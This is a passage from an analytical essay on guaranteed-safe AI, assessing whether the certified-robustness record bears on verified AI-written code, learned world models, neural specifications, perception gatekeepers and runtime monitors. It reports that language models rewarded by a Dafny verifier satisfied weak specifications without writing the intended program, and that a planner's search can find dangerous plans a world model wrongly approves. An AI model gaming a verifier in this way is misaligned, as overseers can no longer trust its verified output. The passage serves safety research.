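Results are weaker on more realistic code. Ganguly and colleagues also had an AI agent write short Rust programs, which they translated into Lean automatically. The translation adds an explicit failure case to any operation that could overflow or read past the end of a list, and the proof has to show that this case never occurs. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Its success rate was 66.7% for programs that solve easy problems and 37.6% for those that solve hard ones.

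Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write the code and proofs for 43 multi-part projects with 2,705 specifications. The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects, and ten were beyond every agent, even when the code was supplied. Ye and colleagues count only finished projects as successes, because the code may contain the bug that an unproved specification was meant to exclude. The agents had most trouble with properties that depend on a whole project and need a long chain of intermediate results.

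In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications across those cases, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The simpler programs were slower but still correct. Certified training similarly changes a network to suit the proof, but networks that are easy to certify make more mistakes.

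### Valid proofs of weak specifications

Ye and colleagues give the example of a bank ledger whose specification requires every new account to have a balance of zero. A program that created the account and erased all the others would satisfy it. Further specifications can exclude such a program, but someone has to think of them. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes. They acknowledge that this can't reveal whether a satisfiable specification is the right one.

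Models trained to pass a verifier can exploit gaps between the specification and what the program is meant to do. Tan trained language models to write Dafny programs by rewarding them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of its maximum, but in some tasks the models had satisfied weak specifications without writing the intended program. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their attempts, the share of verified programs rose less, from 9.7% to 31.1%. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

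The record of certified robustness contains almost no information about how hard it is to write a specification. A norm-ball specification takes one line, and nearly all the difficulty is in the proof. For AI-written software, proofs are becoming easy to produce, and the specification is becoming the harder part.

Software is also unusually well suited to proof. Engineers decide what each programming instruction means, so the world model for a program can be exact as long as the hardware works. A verifier that checks plans for a car or a power grid has no such model, and people who try to build one may end up using neural networks again.

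### Networks in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to produce the world model for very complex settings. A language model could write it as a program, which people could then audit without analysing the language model. But if a network itself predicts what happens next, the verifier needs a sound bound on the network's predictions for every state that a plan might reach.

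A norm-ball bound would supply only part of this, because a prediction can be stable and still wrong. Suppose each predicted step is within a distance δ of what would really happen, and the network's Lipschitz constant is *L*. An error in one step becomes an error in the input to the next, where the network can magnify it by up to *L*. After *n* steps, the total error is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{\,n-1})$$

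With δ at 1 centimetre and *L* at 1, the error after 50 steps is at most 50 centimetres. If *L* is 1.1, the limit rises to about 11.6 metres. The methods used for certified robustness can establish *L* and help keep it low, so their record matters here. But they can't establish δ, because it measures the difference between the network and the real world.

Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit δ on the error.

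The earlier bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)^*n*, allows for such errors. If ε, the chance of a modelling error, is at most 0.0001 per step, a system with a valid proof stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

This formula doesn't depend on the network that proposed the plan, so doubling the certified accuracy of image classifiers wouldn't change the result. The evidence for ε matters instead. By a standard statistical rule, about 30,000 independent test steps without an error would support an ε of 0.0001 with 95% confidence, but only for steps like the ones tested.

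A planner may not keep to such steps. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, which powerful AI is likely to create. If the world model mistakes one dangerous plan in 10,000 for a safe one, a planner that tries 50,000 dangerous plans will find about five that pass. Its search then has the same effect as an adversarial attack on the world model, but is not restricted to a norm ball.

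A large learned simulator therefore has much the same problem as an image classifier, but Ammann expects any networks inside the world model to be small. For small networks, the verified controllers with a few dozen units are a closer precedent than ImageNet classifiers.

### Networks in the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications in formal logic that use neural networks to represent concepts people can't define exactly. A rule might require a household robot to call for help if a person is in distress, and a network's output would determine what counts as distress. The verifier then needs a sound bound on that network's output for every situation the world model allows.

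A norm-ball certificate wouldn't be enough, because those situations don't all lie within a small distance of a known example. It also wouldn't show that the network has learned the right concept. If the network classified a collapsed person as resting, a certificate would prove only that the network makes the same mistake in nearly identical cases.

More training examples may not fix this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data from most sources can't single out the reward function behind people's preferences. Here, too, a planner can search for cases that the network wrongly approves. The robustness record may even make this variant look better than it is, since certified accuracy assumes that an attacker stays inside the ball and that the test labels are right. Hand-written rules don't need the network, but they work only for properties that people can define.

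### Networks that interpret sensors

Whether a plan is safe depends on the starting state, which many systems estimate using cameras. In the self-driving example of Dalrymple and colleagues, the AI includes networks for perception, prediction, planning and control. The verifier can check the planning network's output without analysing the network, but its assumptions include the perception network's output. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the verifier may approve a plan that hits her, even though the proof is valid.

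The safety argument therefore needs a sound limit on perception errors across all the scenes the car might meet. A norm-ball certificate covers only images very close to one photograph. A gatekeeper could still use these certificates as a filter, accepting an image only if the certifier proves its label stable and otherwise switching to a fallback.

LipNeXt's ImageNet results give a rough example of this. Its largest version classified 57% of unaltered images correctly and certified the correct label for about 41% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The table applies these shares to 1,000 images, where *w* is the number of wrong labels that the certifier proves stable.

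| Label | Certified? | Images | Gatekeeper's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 410 | Accept |
| Correct | No | 160 | Fallback |
| Wrong | Yes | *w* | Accept |
| Wrong | No | 430 − *w* | Fallback |

It is tempting to conclude that the other 59% of images trigger the fallback, but that is only the maximum. The gatekeeper doesn't know the correct labels, so it also accepts wrong ones that are stable. The true fallback rate is

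$$\frac{590 - w}{1{,}000}$$

which lies between 16% and 59%, because *w* can be anything from 0 to 430. A larger *w* makes the system look more useful while making it less safe. If *w* is 100, the fallback rate drops to 49%, but about a fifth of the accepted labels are wrong. Certified accuracy leaves out *w*, so it can't show how reliable the accepted labels are.

Even the lowest possible rate would be too high for many uses. At that rate, a car that processed ten images a second would switch to its fallback more than once a second on average. The rate would be lower on an easier task, between 11% and about 18% with LipNeXt's best CIFAR-10 figures.

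### Simpler sensors and runtime monitors

A simpler sensor can make the perception network unnecessary. Suppose the cart from the earlier braking example used a laser rangefinder with a guaranteed error of at most half a metre. The verifier would subtract half a metre from each reading, so a plan that seemed to leave 5 metres before the wall would leave at least 4.5. The guarantee would come from the physics and testing of the device, and no one would have to bound a network's error.

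But a rangefinder can't distinguish a child from a cardboard box, so the specification would have to keep the vehicle away from every object, and the vehicle would sometimes stop for litter. The verified quadrotor that navigates by six lidar distances is an intermediate case, because it still uses a neural network, though a very small one, to estimate its position and motion.

Several sensors can also check one another. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a standard calculation from safety engineering. If two sensors each fail at most once in 1,000 readings and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. The failures would not be independent if fog affected two cameras at once, or if two networks had learned the same mistake from similar data.

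Runtime monitoring improves the bound as well. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of modelling errors in time for a backup controller to prevent harm. The uncaught error rate in the example above falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 per step, and the bound over 1,000 steps rises from 0.905 to

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.990$$

The 90% figure would need separate evidence. A monitor also can't detect an error that its sensors don't pick up. If the monitor relied on the same perception network that missed the pedestrian, the scene would appear to match the world model's predictions until the collision.

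### Which proposals escape the record

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of possible applications but don't sort them by whether safety depends on a trained network, so the sorting in the table is an interpretation.

| Application | Trained network that safety may depend on | Relevance of the robustness record |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | None | Very little |
| Replacing old software with verified versions | None, if people check the inferred specification | Very little |
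| Managing a data centre | None, if the limits are enforceable in software and hardware | Very little |
| Screening DNA sequences | Predictor of which sequences are harmful, unless experts supply a list | Depends on the design |
| Stabilising the climate | Any learned parts of the climate model | Some, but the model's accuracy matters more |
| Driving a car | Perception from cameras | High, unless simpler sensors are enough |
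| Helping people at home | Recognition of people and objects | High |
| Diagnosing disease | Interpretation of medical images | High |

The certified robustness record has the least bearing on applications that concern computers, where the world model can be nearly exact and the proofs are about programs or devices. ARIA's programme has moved into this area by turning towards cybersecurity. The record can also have little bearing on fixed plans for well-understood machines, if simple sensors supply the starting state. But most applications that would put AI among people in ordinary surroundings still need a network to recognise what is there, and a gatekeeper that checks only the resulting plan leaves that network unverified.
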